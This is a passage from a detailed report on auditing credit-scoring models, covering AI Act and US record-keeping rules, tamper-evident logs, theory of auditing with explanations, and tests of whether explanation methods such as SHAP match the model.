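The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the AI Act requires in the much longer file for high-risk systems. The file must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and any trade-offs. It must also include datasheets where relevant, accuracy for particular groups, potentially discriminatory effects, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An auditor could use the file to check whether the lender's tests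 covered people like the woman. But it will not contain her score, and a well-documented system can still use the wrong credit file.

### Logs that reveal later changes

The lender keeps the records that might prove it wrong, so it could be tempted to edit them. Tamper-evident logs make such edits detectable. They rely on digests, which are short codes computed from files. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing even one digit in the file almost certainly changes the digest.

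In the simplest design, a hash chain, each entry's digest also covers the digest before it:

digest(n) = H( record(n), digest(n − 1) )

Here H is the function that computes the digest. If the lender changes a score in entry 500, that entry's digest no longer matches. Correcting the digest causes a mismatch in entry 501, and so on to the end of the log.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a small program that keeps such a log. In 2,000 random trials, the program detected all four kinds of alteration that Nakrani made. This follows from the mathematics, so the trials mainly show that the program works as designed. Recording an event took tens of microseconds.

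A hash chain has two weaknesses. Someone can cut off the end of the log, and what remains will still pass the check. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a tool for screen-sharing assistants, acknowledges that its chain accepts a shortened log and even an empty one. The lender could also rewrite an entry and recompute every later digest. Both are much harder to do undetected if the lender regularly sends the latest digest to an outsider, such as a regulator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the protection of Amazon's log service depends on trusting Amazon. That does not work if the company running the log is a party to the dispute, as the lender would be here.

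A Merkle tree is more convenient when there are many records. It combines digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one digest remains. To prove that the woman's record is among 10,000, the lender has to supply only 14 other digests, so the auditor doesn't need to see any other customer's data. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that a public system for monitoring website certificates already uses this method. The paper also notes that logging does not by itself satisfy the AI Act's requirements for human oversight.

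Recording speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for lenders. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) collects published figures ranging from about 130 entries a second for one hash chain to about 700,000 for a tree of digests. Even 130 a second would be enough for 11 million decisions a day. The figures come from different systems, so they don't reliably show which design is fastest.

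None of these designs can detect an entry that was false when the lender made it. If the lender logs a stranger's missed payments under the woman's name, the log will keep that error unchanged.

### A proposal for signed evidence packets

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, September 2026) proposes a way to stop lenders from choosing a convenient explanation after the fact. A lender would first publish a diagram of how it thinks applicants' characteristics affect its decisions. It would mark each route from a protected characteristic, such as sex, to the decision as acceptable or forbidden. For example, it might accept a route that runs through debt but forbid a direct one.

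The lender would then create a signed packet for every decision. The packet contains the inputs, the result, the effect of each route, a counterfactual explanation, the time, and the versions of the model and policy. It also contains a digest of the diagram, so the lender cannot secretly replace the diagram with one that looks better. Digests of the packets go into a Merkle tree.

The proposal also measures discrimination as the share of applicants whose decision would change if their sex changed but affected the result only through forbidden routes. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested it on 10,000 simulated applicants whose overall characteristics resembled official figures on Palestinian borrowers. The measure was 0% when sex affected decisions only through acceptable routes and rose to 43% when they added a direct penalty for one sex. Comparing approval rates could not separate the two cases as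 cleanly, because it also counts differences that arise through acceptable routes.

The result depends heavily on the diagram. When the two researchers left the direct route out of it, the measure fell from 43% to 1.2%, although the simulated lender's discrimination had not changed. A lender that omitted the route, by mistake or on purpose, could issue thousands of properly signed packets with almost no sign of discrimination. Publishing the diagram at least lets outsiders object to the lender's assumptions.

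Kareem and Çeliktaş also test a penalty for applicants over 55, which they present as discrimination by proxy, with a measure of 39%. But in the simulation they describe, age does not depend on sex, so it is unclear how age could be a proxy for sex.

They also used a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit records. Their measure was 20%, while the approval rates of men and women differed by about 9 percentage points. They conclude that ordinary comparisons understate the harm. This result is weaker evidence than the simulation, because they assumed that a direct route existed and nobody knows how much discrimination the German data contain.

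The software seems fast enough, but the reported speeds are hard to reconcile. A single thread built 10,000 packets in 0.12 seconds, or about 82,000 a second, yet 32 workers together built only about 4,120 a second. The design also depends on the packet issuer being honest, and Kareem and Çeliktaş leave trials at a working lender to future work. For now, the proposal is a good way to hold a lender to its stated assumptions, but it has not been shown to expose a lender that lies.

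### What the AI Act makes companies keep

The AI Act requires documents about the system and logs of its use, but it does not prescribe a decision record like the woman's. The duties below are in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the July amendments marked. They apply from December 2027 for credit scoring and the other stand-alone uses in Annex III, subject to the exemption for older systems.

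| Article | Who must act | What the duty covers | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 18 | Provider | Technical documentation with the contents of Annex IV | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that let the deployer interpret the output and collect the logs | No period given |
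| 19 | Provider | Logs under its control | As long as the purpose requires, and normally at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Logs under its control | The same |

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the logs, none of which is checking an individual refusal: identifying risks and major changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its use. The article sets minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. A provider of credit-scoring software could argue that logs of errors and average scores are enough. An auditor could reply that the Act also requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and that a system meant to assess individuals must therefore log individual decisions. The auditor's reading seems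 better, but the text can be read either way.

Technical standards may reduce that leeway. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a related European one had gone out for comment. Companies that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the Act. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each prediction and tracking training runs and dataset versions, so that engineers can reconstruct how a model was developed.

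Of these provisions, Article 13 comes closest to requiring providers to make explanations possible. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information "relevant to explain its output". A provider whose system has no such capabilities might therefore have nothing to describe, but the Act still requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its results.

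The retention periods could disadvantage someone who complains late. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, but an employer might lawfully delete its logs after six months. A rejected applicant who asked in the seventh month could be entitled to an explanation that nobody could check. Banks must keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law requires, so that law will determine how long they keep them. The ten-year period for technical documentation starts when the system goes on the market, so if a lender is still using the system in the eleventh year, the provider may already have discarded the documentation.

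National authorities can ask providers for both the documentation and the logs. These articles don't give the woman access to either, but she can request her personal data under the GDPR. Small and medium-sized providers may submit the information listed in Annex IV on a simplified form. The European Union's amendments extend this option to somewhat larger companies.

### American bank guidance since April 2026

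In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep several fields of the decision record for 25 months after notifying a consumer of their decision: the application, the recorded information they used to evaluate it and the reasons they sent. The regulation does not expressly require lenders to keep a working copy of the model, which an auditor would need to rerun the decision.

Bank supervisors have separate guidance on models. The main document was SR 11-7, from 2011, until the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance describes good practice in developing, testing and monitoring models, and is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

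SR 26-2 advises banks to examine whether a model's design is sound. It says that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for some models than assessing their underlying theory. For example, a bank could use Shapley shares to check whether its model gives sensible weight to debt. The guidance does not specify which measures to use or how faithful they must be. It also defines model risk by the possible financial consequences, so a bank could follow it and still send customers poor reasons for its decisions.

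The guidance describes a model inventory as common industry practice and adequate documentation as helpful, but it requires neither. Supervisors will not criticize banks solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe banking or a violation of law. One such violation is failing to give accurate reasons for refusing credit.

SR 26-2 also leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for these systems themselves. The guidance therefore covers a boosted-tree model that scores applicants but not a language model that reads their bank statements. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version issued by the OCC, which supervises national banks, announced that the agencies planned to ask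 for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which dealt more directly with decisions like the woman's.

### Privacy, secrecy and old software

Decision records gather a person's income, debts and mistakes in one place, which makes them attractive to thieves and curious employees. AESIA recommends logging everyone who opens a record and securely deleting records the organisation no longer needs, unless they are part of a legal case. Deletion conflicts with a log that nobody is supposed to alter, but the lender can avoid the conflict by storing the personal data separately and putting only their digests in the log. It can then delete the data without breaking the chain. It should add a random code to the data before computing each digest, because otherwise someone could guess a simple entry, such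 as an income, by trying every likely value.

Storing less data from the start protects privacy better but weakens the audit. *PerceptFence* logs information about each action but not the raw text on the screen. A lender that did the same could prove when it refused the woman and which model it used, but the auditor could not rerun her case.

Storing the records is easy. If each record took 10 kilobytes, a lender making a million decisions a year would need about 100 gigabytes for ten years of records, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Keeping the old models working is harder. A model from 2026 may depend on software that no longer runs in 2033, so the lender has to preserve the whole software environment and test it from time to time.

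A lender that buys scores from a vendor may not have the model. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods as proprietary, but it still expects banks to understand and test the products they buy. If the woman's score came from a vendor, the lender might have only the data it sent and the score of 555 it received. The auditor could check the cut-off and the letter, but would need the vendor's help to rerun the model or recompute the explanation.

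A lender can reduce this problem by requiring in the contract that the vendor keep old versions and rerun cases for an auditor. The auditor could work on the vendor's premises without taking a copy of the code, which would protect most trade secrets. Small lenders may find it hard to get such terms. The AI Act helps only partly, because its rule on written agreements for technical access covers contracts between a provider and the companies that supply it with parts, not contracts between a provider and the lender that uses the finished system.

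## What theory says about auditing with explanations

An auditor who may not look inside a lender's model can still learn about it by sending it made-up applicants and seeing whom it refuses. The auditor might want to know, for example, whether the model ever changes its decision because of an applicant's sex. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how many made-up applicants this takes and how far that number falls if the lender also explains each decision. The reduction can be large, but only if the auditor knows what kind of model it is and the lender tells the truth.

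### The cost without explanations

In their formal version of an audit, the auditor sends one case at a time. The lender returns the result and an explanation of a type both sides agreed on beforehand. The auditor then either sends another case or stops and gives a verdict.

The verdict is about pairs of applicants who are identical except in one feature, such as sex. The feature affects a pair if the model approves one applicant and refuses the other. If the feature affects no pairs, the auditor must never report that it matters. If it affects more than a share e of all pairs, the auditor must report that it matters, with at most a probability d of failing to do so. There is no guarantee if the feature affects some pairs but no more than a share e.

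The simplest method is to try random pairs and ignore the explanations. The chance that n pairs in a row all fail to respond is at most (1 − e)ⁿ, so the auditor needs about

n = (1/e) × ln(1/d)

pairs. For e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, that is about 300. The method works for any model but is slow when an effect is rare. At the bank that gave its customer a risk score of 0.58, missed payments changed the decision only for people who had recently moved. If one pair in 10,000 met that condition, the auditor would need about 30,000 pairs.

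### One counterfactual is enough for a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. An auditor needs only one counterfactual explanation to find out whether such a model uses a feature, provided that the explanation is the nearest case with a different result.

Suppose the weights are 2, 0 and −1 and the threshold is 1. The case (0, 5, 0) has a total of 0, so it fails. The shortest way to the threshold is to change the features in proportion to their weights, by t × (2, 0, −1). This raises the total by t × (2² + 0² + 1²) = 5t, so t must be 0.2, and the nearest boundary point is (0.4, 5, −0.2). The counterfactual lies a tiny step further in the same direction. Because the second feature is still 5, its weight must be zero, so it cannot affect the result for anyone.

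The auditor now knows this for certain without having learned the threshold or the exact weights. Without the explanation, the auditor would have to estimate the weights from approvals and refusals, and the number of cases needed would grow with the number of features.

The proof depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If the lender adds up the sizes of the changes instead, the nearest boundary point is (0.5, 5, 0), and the third feature stays the same even though the model uses it. A lender might well prefer this measure for its letters because it tends to produce short advice, such as repaying €13,000 of debt. An auditor therefore can't assume that the model ignores every feature the letter leaves out. Rounding can cause the same mistake. If the second weight were 0.001, the counterfactual would change that feature by only about 0.0002, which rounds to zero at two decimal places.

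### Rules and tree paths

An anchor explanation is a rule for which the model gives the same result in at least a stated share of the cases the rule covers. An auditor may learn nothing new even from a rule without exceptions. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below €30,000. The auditor knows there is a minimum income, but not what it is, and tests an applicant who earns €20,000. The lender refuses and explains that it refuses everyone who earns €20,000 or less. This rule has no exceptions, but the auditor could have worked it out from the refusal. Yadav and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an auditor who receives anchors for a linear model needs about as many cases as one who receives no explanations.

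Anchors did help in their experiments. On a dataset about incomes, the auditor needed fewer than half as many cases with anchors to estimate the model at least as well as without them. But these anchors were informative because they covered a box around each test case, and a lender might choose less informative ones and still be truthful.

For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path, which is the series of questions that led to the applicant's result. If one of these questions concerns sex, the auditor can stop. Otherwise the auditor changes one of the applicant's answers to send her down another branch, avoiding cases that would follow a path already seen. Yadav and colleagues tried this 1,000 times on each of several trees that predicted whether credit card customers would default.

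| Maximum depth of the tree | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that ask about sex | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| 12 | 629 | 6 | 36 | 276 |
| 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

The saving is impressive, but the two methods detect slightly different things. Random testing stops when changing a person's sex changes the result, while the path method stops when it finds a split on sex in the tree, even if both branches lead to a refusal. Finding such a split might be enough for an auditor checking that the lender does not consider sex at all, but it doesn't prove that anyone received a different decision.

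All of these trees also used the feature, so the averages measure how quickly the auditor can detect its use, not how long it takes to confirm that a model doesn't use it. To be sure that a tree never splits on sex, the auditor would have to see every path, and the deepest tree had 1,030 nodes.

### If the auditor does not know the kind of model

The proof for linear models would fail if the lender were secretly using a more complicated model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examined how much an auditor who knows little about the model can learn from an explanation. They call an explanation informative if it lets the auditor rule out some pattern of results for other people that the auditor could not rule out from the decision alone.

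SHAP values and anchors that have exceptions are never informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can treat a tiny group of cases differently from all their neighbours. For any explanation the woman with 555 points receives, and any results for the other applicants the auditor checks, some tree produces both. No finite number of SHAP values solves this problem. If the auditor knows the tree's maximum depth, both kinds of explanation become informative, because the number of branches is limited.

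The result even covers models that add up one curve per feature, like the explainable boosting machine. SHAP correctly reports what the woman's debt contributed to her score. But if the curve for debt can jump any number of times, the auditor cannot infer anything from this contribution about someone who owes €1,000 less, and would need to see the curve itself.

Counterfactuals are informative for all these models if they are guaranteed to be the nearest. If no change smaller than repaying €13,000 would get the woman a loan, the auditor knows that the lender would refuse everyone who differs from her by less than that. In practice, the software usually searches by trial and error and may miss a nearer case, so the auditor learns only that one hypothetical applicant would be approved.

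This theory is strict because it counts only what the auditor can rule out with certainty. An auditor might reasonably accept a conclusion that is very probably right, but Günther and colleagues leave that case for future work. Real models are also limited in size, and a lender could disclose the number and depth of its trees without revealing much of its method. For a model with thousands of branches, though, this might still rule out very little.

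### If the lender may be lying

A lender could answer all of an auditor's queries with a different model from the one it uses on real applicants. Yadav and colleagues see no way to detect this from the answers alone, and suggest that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries instead. An auditor can partly check for a substitute model by rerunning old applications from the decision records.

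The lender might instead give true results but false explanations. Checking the explanations can then take more work than auditing without them. Suppose the lender gives a rule and says it holds for 90% of the cases it covers. The auditor can sample cases the rule covers and count how many get the stated result. By the standard formula, the auditor needs ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 cases, to guarantee an estimate within one percentage point with a 5% chance of error. Without explanations, 300 random pairs, or 600 cases, would be enough to detect a feature that affects 1% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that if the lender is likely to lie, auditing without anchors takes less work than verifying them. A rule said to have no exceptions is easier to check, since one exception disproves it, but the auditor might still need about 300 cases for each rule.

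An auditor can easily check that a counterfactual changes the result by submitting it to the model. Confirming that no nearer case would also change the result is much harder, and for some types of model it is computationally infeasible. The one-query proof for linear models depends on the counterfactual being the nearest case that changes the result.

Applicants who pool their refusal letters are in a weaker position than an auditor because they can't choose which cases to test. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied explanations that describe how a model treats people similar to the recipient. To check such an explanation, applicants need decisions about other people it applies to. The number of letters they need is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people each explanation covers, which can be tiny. In one simple artificial example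 with 20 features, any linear explanation that was right for more than five-sixths of the cases it covered applied to less than one case in a billion. Checking is easier for rules about data with few features, and the result does not cover SHAP. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model than decisions and explanations provide.

Cryptography could supply some of the missing trust. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender publishes a code that commits it to one model. With each decision, the lender sends a mathematical proof that it computed the LIME explanation correctly from that model. The applicant's software can check the proof without learning the model's weights. For small neural networks, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took about an eighth of a second. The proof prevents the lender from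 swapping models or inventing explanations, but it can't show that LIME was a good method or that the applicant's data were correct.

### Who should choose the explanation

The central argument of *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) is that a correctly computed explanation can still be the one that suits the lender best. Many explanations fit the same decision, and the lender influences which one the applicant sees by choosing the method, its settings, the reference data and the model. In a standard German credit dataset, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

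This variety does little harm when everyone has the same goal, as when engineers look for a fault. But a lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests, because the applicant may want to prove discrimination and the lender would prefer an explanation that she cannot contest. Providers can also mislead on purpose, but the problem arises even when they are honest, since often no fact makes one accurate explanation the right one. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the lender's explanations cannot achieve the law's objectives. They recommend that an auditor with query access to the model ignore those explanations and test its decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups.

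An auditor with access to the model can compute the explanations instead of the lender, fixing the method and the reference in advance and applying them to every case. The lender then no longer chooses the explanation, though it still chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues partly accept this argument. They say that the auditor's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and that what matters is who designs and runs them.

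They go further and say that explanations are useless once the auditor can query the model. The experiment with tree paths seems to contradict this, since paths reduced the average number of queries from 176 to 17. But the auditor can't work out a path from results alone. Either the lender has to disclose it truthfully, or the auditor needs the tree, in which case they can search it directly for questions about sex. The saving therefore matters mostly when someone trustworthy runs a confidential model on the auditor's behalf.

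None of this helps an applicant who receives only the letter. A rule that prescribed one method and one reference would narrow the lender's choice much further than Regulation B does. The lender could no longer pick a different method or reference for each applicant, though the resulting explanation still would not be the only correct one.

Auditors who compute their own explanations can also misread them. A common shortcut is to average the size of a feature's SHAP values over many people and treat the feature as unused if the average is near zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that the average can be exactly zero even when the feature changes the results. They fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values, so that one person's income may end up next to another's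 debt. If the average is still close to zero, the auditor can conclude that the feature has little effect on the model's output for the shuffled data.

### What a feature's share cannot prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that even if debt is reported to have taken 60 points off a score, a little less debt would not necessarily have raised it. People who see the 60-point figure will probably assume that it would have.

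Suppose a model that uses only debt gives 625 points to the reference applicant, who owes €6,000, and 555 points to a second applicant, who owes €20,000. Debt's share is then −70. The score might fall steadily by 5 points for every €1,000 of debt, so repaying €2,000 would gain the second applicant 10 points. Or it might fall by all 70 points between €6,000 and €10,000 and then stay level, so repaying €2,000 would gain her nothing. Her score could even fall at first as she repaid her debt. The share is the same in all three cases because it compares her with the reference applicant and does not describe how the score changes near her current debt.

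The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference from the reference. And if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature must get the share it would have had alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method often used on neural networks. Suppose someone uses a share to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to a feature near one case, such as "rising" and "falling". Then

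worst-case rate of correct "rising" verdicts + worst-case rate of correct "falling" verdicts ≤ 1

A coin toss also achieves a total of 1, so no way of reading the share is guaranteed to do better. The proof works because, for any behaviour near the applicant and any share, some model has both. Its behaviour further away, where the reference applicants are, can be chosen to produce that share.

This result describes the worst case and requires a class of models flexible enough to contain such examples. Neural networks usually are, but linear models are not, and SHAP describes linear models correctly. The theorem as stated also does not directly cover decision trees, whose output changes in steps, although the results of Günther and colleagues do. The problem also arises outside contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for one family of simple curves with a single feature, the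 share has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the models. SHAP also performed close to guessing in almost all of their experiments with trained neural networks.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that giving each feature a separate share can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated. It proposes giving one share to a group of features instead.

A refusal letter can be accurate despite the theorem. A lender that lists the features on which an applicant fell furthest behind a reference group is making a comparison, which SHAP can report accurately. It is a mistake to use that comparison as advice, or as proof that the model ignores a feature. Researchers who used SHAP to study clinical trials made the second mistake when they took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

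Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a specific question and then running the model on enough nearby cases to answer it. In their example, an auditor tests whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the features do, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives about five runs. A laptop can run many credit models 20,000 times in less than a minute, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features the auditor varies together, so the auditor should choose them carefully.

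## Tests of whether explanations match the model

An auditor with access to a lender's model can test whether the reasons in a refusal letter match how the model made the decision. But researchers measure this match, called faithfulness, in several ways, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Even if the reasons pass every test, another model might reach the same decision for different reasons.

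### Four kinds of test

The most direct test changes the features that an explanation names and checks whether the score moves. Suppose the woman who scored 555 received a letter giving debt and missed payments as the reasons. The auditor replaces both with the values of the reference applicant, who scored 700, and runs the model again:

removal effect = score with the named features replaced − original score

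Her score rises by 125 points, to 680. Replacing income and missed payments would have raised it by 95, and replacing income and debt by 90, so the letter listed the pair with the largest effect. The auditor can also do the reverse and give the reference applicant only her debt and missed payments. His score falls to 595, which is closer to her 555 than any other pair would bring it. Computer scientists call the removal measure comprehensiveness and the retention measure sufficiency.

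If the letter could give only one reason, the two measures would favor different ones. Debt does better on removal, because replacing her debt raises her score by 70 points, while replacing her missed payments raises it by 55. Missed payments do better on retention, because giving the reference applicant only her missed payments lowers his score to 645, while giving him only her debt lowers it to 650.

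If the explanation contains numbers, the auditor can test those as well. A measure called infidelity is the average, over a set of changes to the applicant's data, of

(predicted change in score − actual change in score)²

The result depends on which changes are tested. Changing one feature at a time would gain her 40, 70 or 55 points, so her Shapley shares of 30, 60 and 55 are 10 points too low for the first two features. Changing all three together would gain her 145 points, which is exactly the sum of the shares.

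All these measures can fail regardless of the explanation's quality, because replacing features may create an applicant unlike anyone in the training data. Her score may then change only because the model is unreliable for such unfamiliar inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, describes one remedy, in which researchers delete the features that a method ranks highest, retrain the model without them, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting random features. This avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it tests the retrained model rather than the one that refused the woman.

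A different kind of test uses a model whose true reasons the researcher already knows. For text models, the researcher can plant a word in the training data that gives away the right answer, check that the trained model relies on it, and see whether the explanation method ranks it near the top. The simplest measure is

recovery = true reasons among the explanation's top k ÷ all true reasons

A good result shows that the method can find a reason of that kind, but not that it would find a weaker reason, or one that matters only in combination with others, in a real credit model. A cruder check replaces the trained model's weights with random numbers. This erases everything the model learned, so the explanation should change. A method needs to pass this check, but passing is only weak evidence that its explanations match the model. Guided backpropagation, a method for explaining image classifiers,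 failed it.

Researchers can also compare the rankings that two methods produce for the same decision:

agreement = features in both top-k lists ÷ k

If two explanation methods each produce a letter with four reasons, and the letters share three of them, the agreement is 0.75. This score can be calculated without knowing the true reasons, so it can be high even when both methods are wrong in the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model with an adjustable level of disagreement between explanation methods, so a lender could raise the agreement without changing how it calculates its explanations.

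The last kind of test changes the applicant's data slightly and looks at how much her explanation changes. With φ for the list of shares, x for her data and r for a small distance, the measure is

instability = largest ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ for any y within r of x

If a test measures how much explanations differ between similar people, a lender could get a perfect score of zero by sending everyone the same explanation. Faithful explanations might score badly, because some models treat similar people differently. If a model adds a large penalty at the third missed payment, someone with three missed payments should get a different explanation from someone with two.

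### How often methods disagree

Data scientists often find that two explanation methods give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

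The researchers then measured the disagreement by applying six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. The two most relevant here were records of 4,937 defendants, with seven features each, and of 1,000 German loan applicants, with twenty each. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, possibly because it has more features. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression models.

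In a final experiment, data scientists and academic researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When a version of SHAP disagreed with another method, they chose SHAP two-thirds of the time.

Experiments by Krishna and colleagues show that a lender free to choose its explanation method can often choose between different reasons for the same decision. They do not establish which explanations were right, or that most are false, since two methods may disagree because they measure different things.

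### FinRegLab's tests of lenders' tools

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and two Stanford professors ran the best test of explanation tools on real credit data, and first published their results in April 2022. The updated edition, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), describes a main task in which tools from five technology companies and four open-source tools were used to name four reasons for each of 3,000 refusals.

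The data came from a large American credit bureau and covered 2009 to 2017. The researchers treated the credit card applicants as refused because a boosted-tree model put their risk of default above 10%. They also used the tools to explain other models, from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers used two indirect tests. First, they checked whether the model also refused other applicants who resembled the refused person on the four named features. Second, they improved those four features and compared the fall in predicted risk with the fall from improving random features or features closely correlated with the named ones.

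Some tools passed both tests, even on the complex models. Others did no better than naming features at random. All the successful tools used SHAP and picked the features with the largest shares counting against the applicant. Tools that used LIME, or that picked the largest SHAP shares regardless of direction, worked well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Ignoring direction is a serious mistake in a refusal letter, because the lender might list a feature that helped the applicant.

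The two tests also gave different impressions of the same tools. With the best tools, the model refused most of the similar applicants too, which suggests that the named features mattered. Yet improving those features lowered the predicted risk only modestly. Blattner and colleagues explain that a complex model spreads its weight over many related features. If it separately counts mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, improving one count leaves the other two unchanged. Most of the disagreement between good tools on complex models had the same cause and disappeared when the researchers grouped related features.

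In a second task, the companies had to suggest changes that would let each refused person qualify within a year, ideally to no more than four features. On complex models, the changes often weren't enough for the person to qualify unless they were very many or unrealistically large. The 3,000 people were a random sample of those refused, and some may have been far from approval, so applicants who only just failed might get more useful advice.

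These tests suggest that a lender can find tools that identify relevant features in a complex model, but it has to test them, because even a well-known tool like SHAP is not guaranteed to work. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature descriptions, so they could not check how lenders turn features into the phrases that applicants read in the letter.

### Two models that agree on the decision but not the reasons

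The tests so far treat the lender's choice of model as fixed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) examines whether the reasons for a decision would be the same if a different model had made the same decision, and reports that they often would not.

The study used 24 datasets, covering subjects from credit and health care to physics. It trained three kinds of boosted trees, a random forest and a logistic regression on each dataset, using three random seeds, for a total of 360 models. It then kept only the cases in which all five models made the same yes-or-no prediction, about 68% of those tested. For each case, it computed SHAP values for every model and compared the five feature rankings in pairs, for a total of 93,510 comparisons from 9,351 cases.

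Thackshanaramana measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of the comparisons and below 0.3 in 18%. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models but 0.415 between a tree model and a logistic regression.

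The differences often involved the features that would appear in a letter. The two models' top three features differed in 76.8% of comparisons, and in 8% they had none in common. Thackshanaramana also looked at 200 people in a census dataset for whom boosted trees and logistic regression made the same prediction about income. The trees mostly relied on marital status, family relationship and occupation, and the logistic regression on education, sex and age. An auditor who looked for "sex" among the top features would be concerned only about the logistic regression. But the trees may use much of the same information, because the relationship feature includes values such as "husband" and "wife".

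A further experiment added neural networks.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The type of model clearly matters, but it is not the only cause of disagreement, since two neural networks disagreed almost as often as a linear model and a tree model. Thackshanaramana suspects this is because training starts from random weights and can arrive at different solutions that predict about equally well.

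The study presents another experiment as its central result. On 20 datasets, boosted trees trained twice on the same data with different seeds gave perfectly matching rankings, while 61.9% of comparisons between boosted trees and logistic regression fell below 0.5. This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the perfect match probably compares a model with itself. With its default settings, which the main study used, this boosted-tree software normally builds the same model whatever the seed. The gap between 0.676 and 0.415 in the main study is a fairer measure, because it compares different tree programs.

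Other aspects of the study's design may have widened that gap. The models agreed on the answer but not necessarily on the score, so one might have put an applicant's risk at 51% and another at 90%. The logistic regression was about three percentage points less accurate on average than the tree models. The study also used different versions of SHAP for the trees and the logistic regression, and the two versions may treat missing features differently. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078, although LIME's straight-line approximations would make any two models look more alike.

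Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions between features, which trees can represent but linear models cannot, and offers a proof that more data would not close it. The proof also implies that the gap would vanish if no features interacted, which seems too strong. If debt mattered only above €10,000, a tree could reproduce that threshold while a logistic regression would fit a slope, so their rankings could differ without any interaction.

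### What this means for a lender with a choice of models

Suppose the lender that refused the woman had also built a scorecard, which takes 30 points off her score for income, 50 for debt and 65 for missed payments. She would score 555 on it too, but the main reason for refusing her would be missed payments, whereas under the lender's actual model it is debt. A letter giving the main reason from either model would be faithful to that model, and an auditor who tested the letter against it would find nothing wrong.

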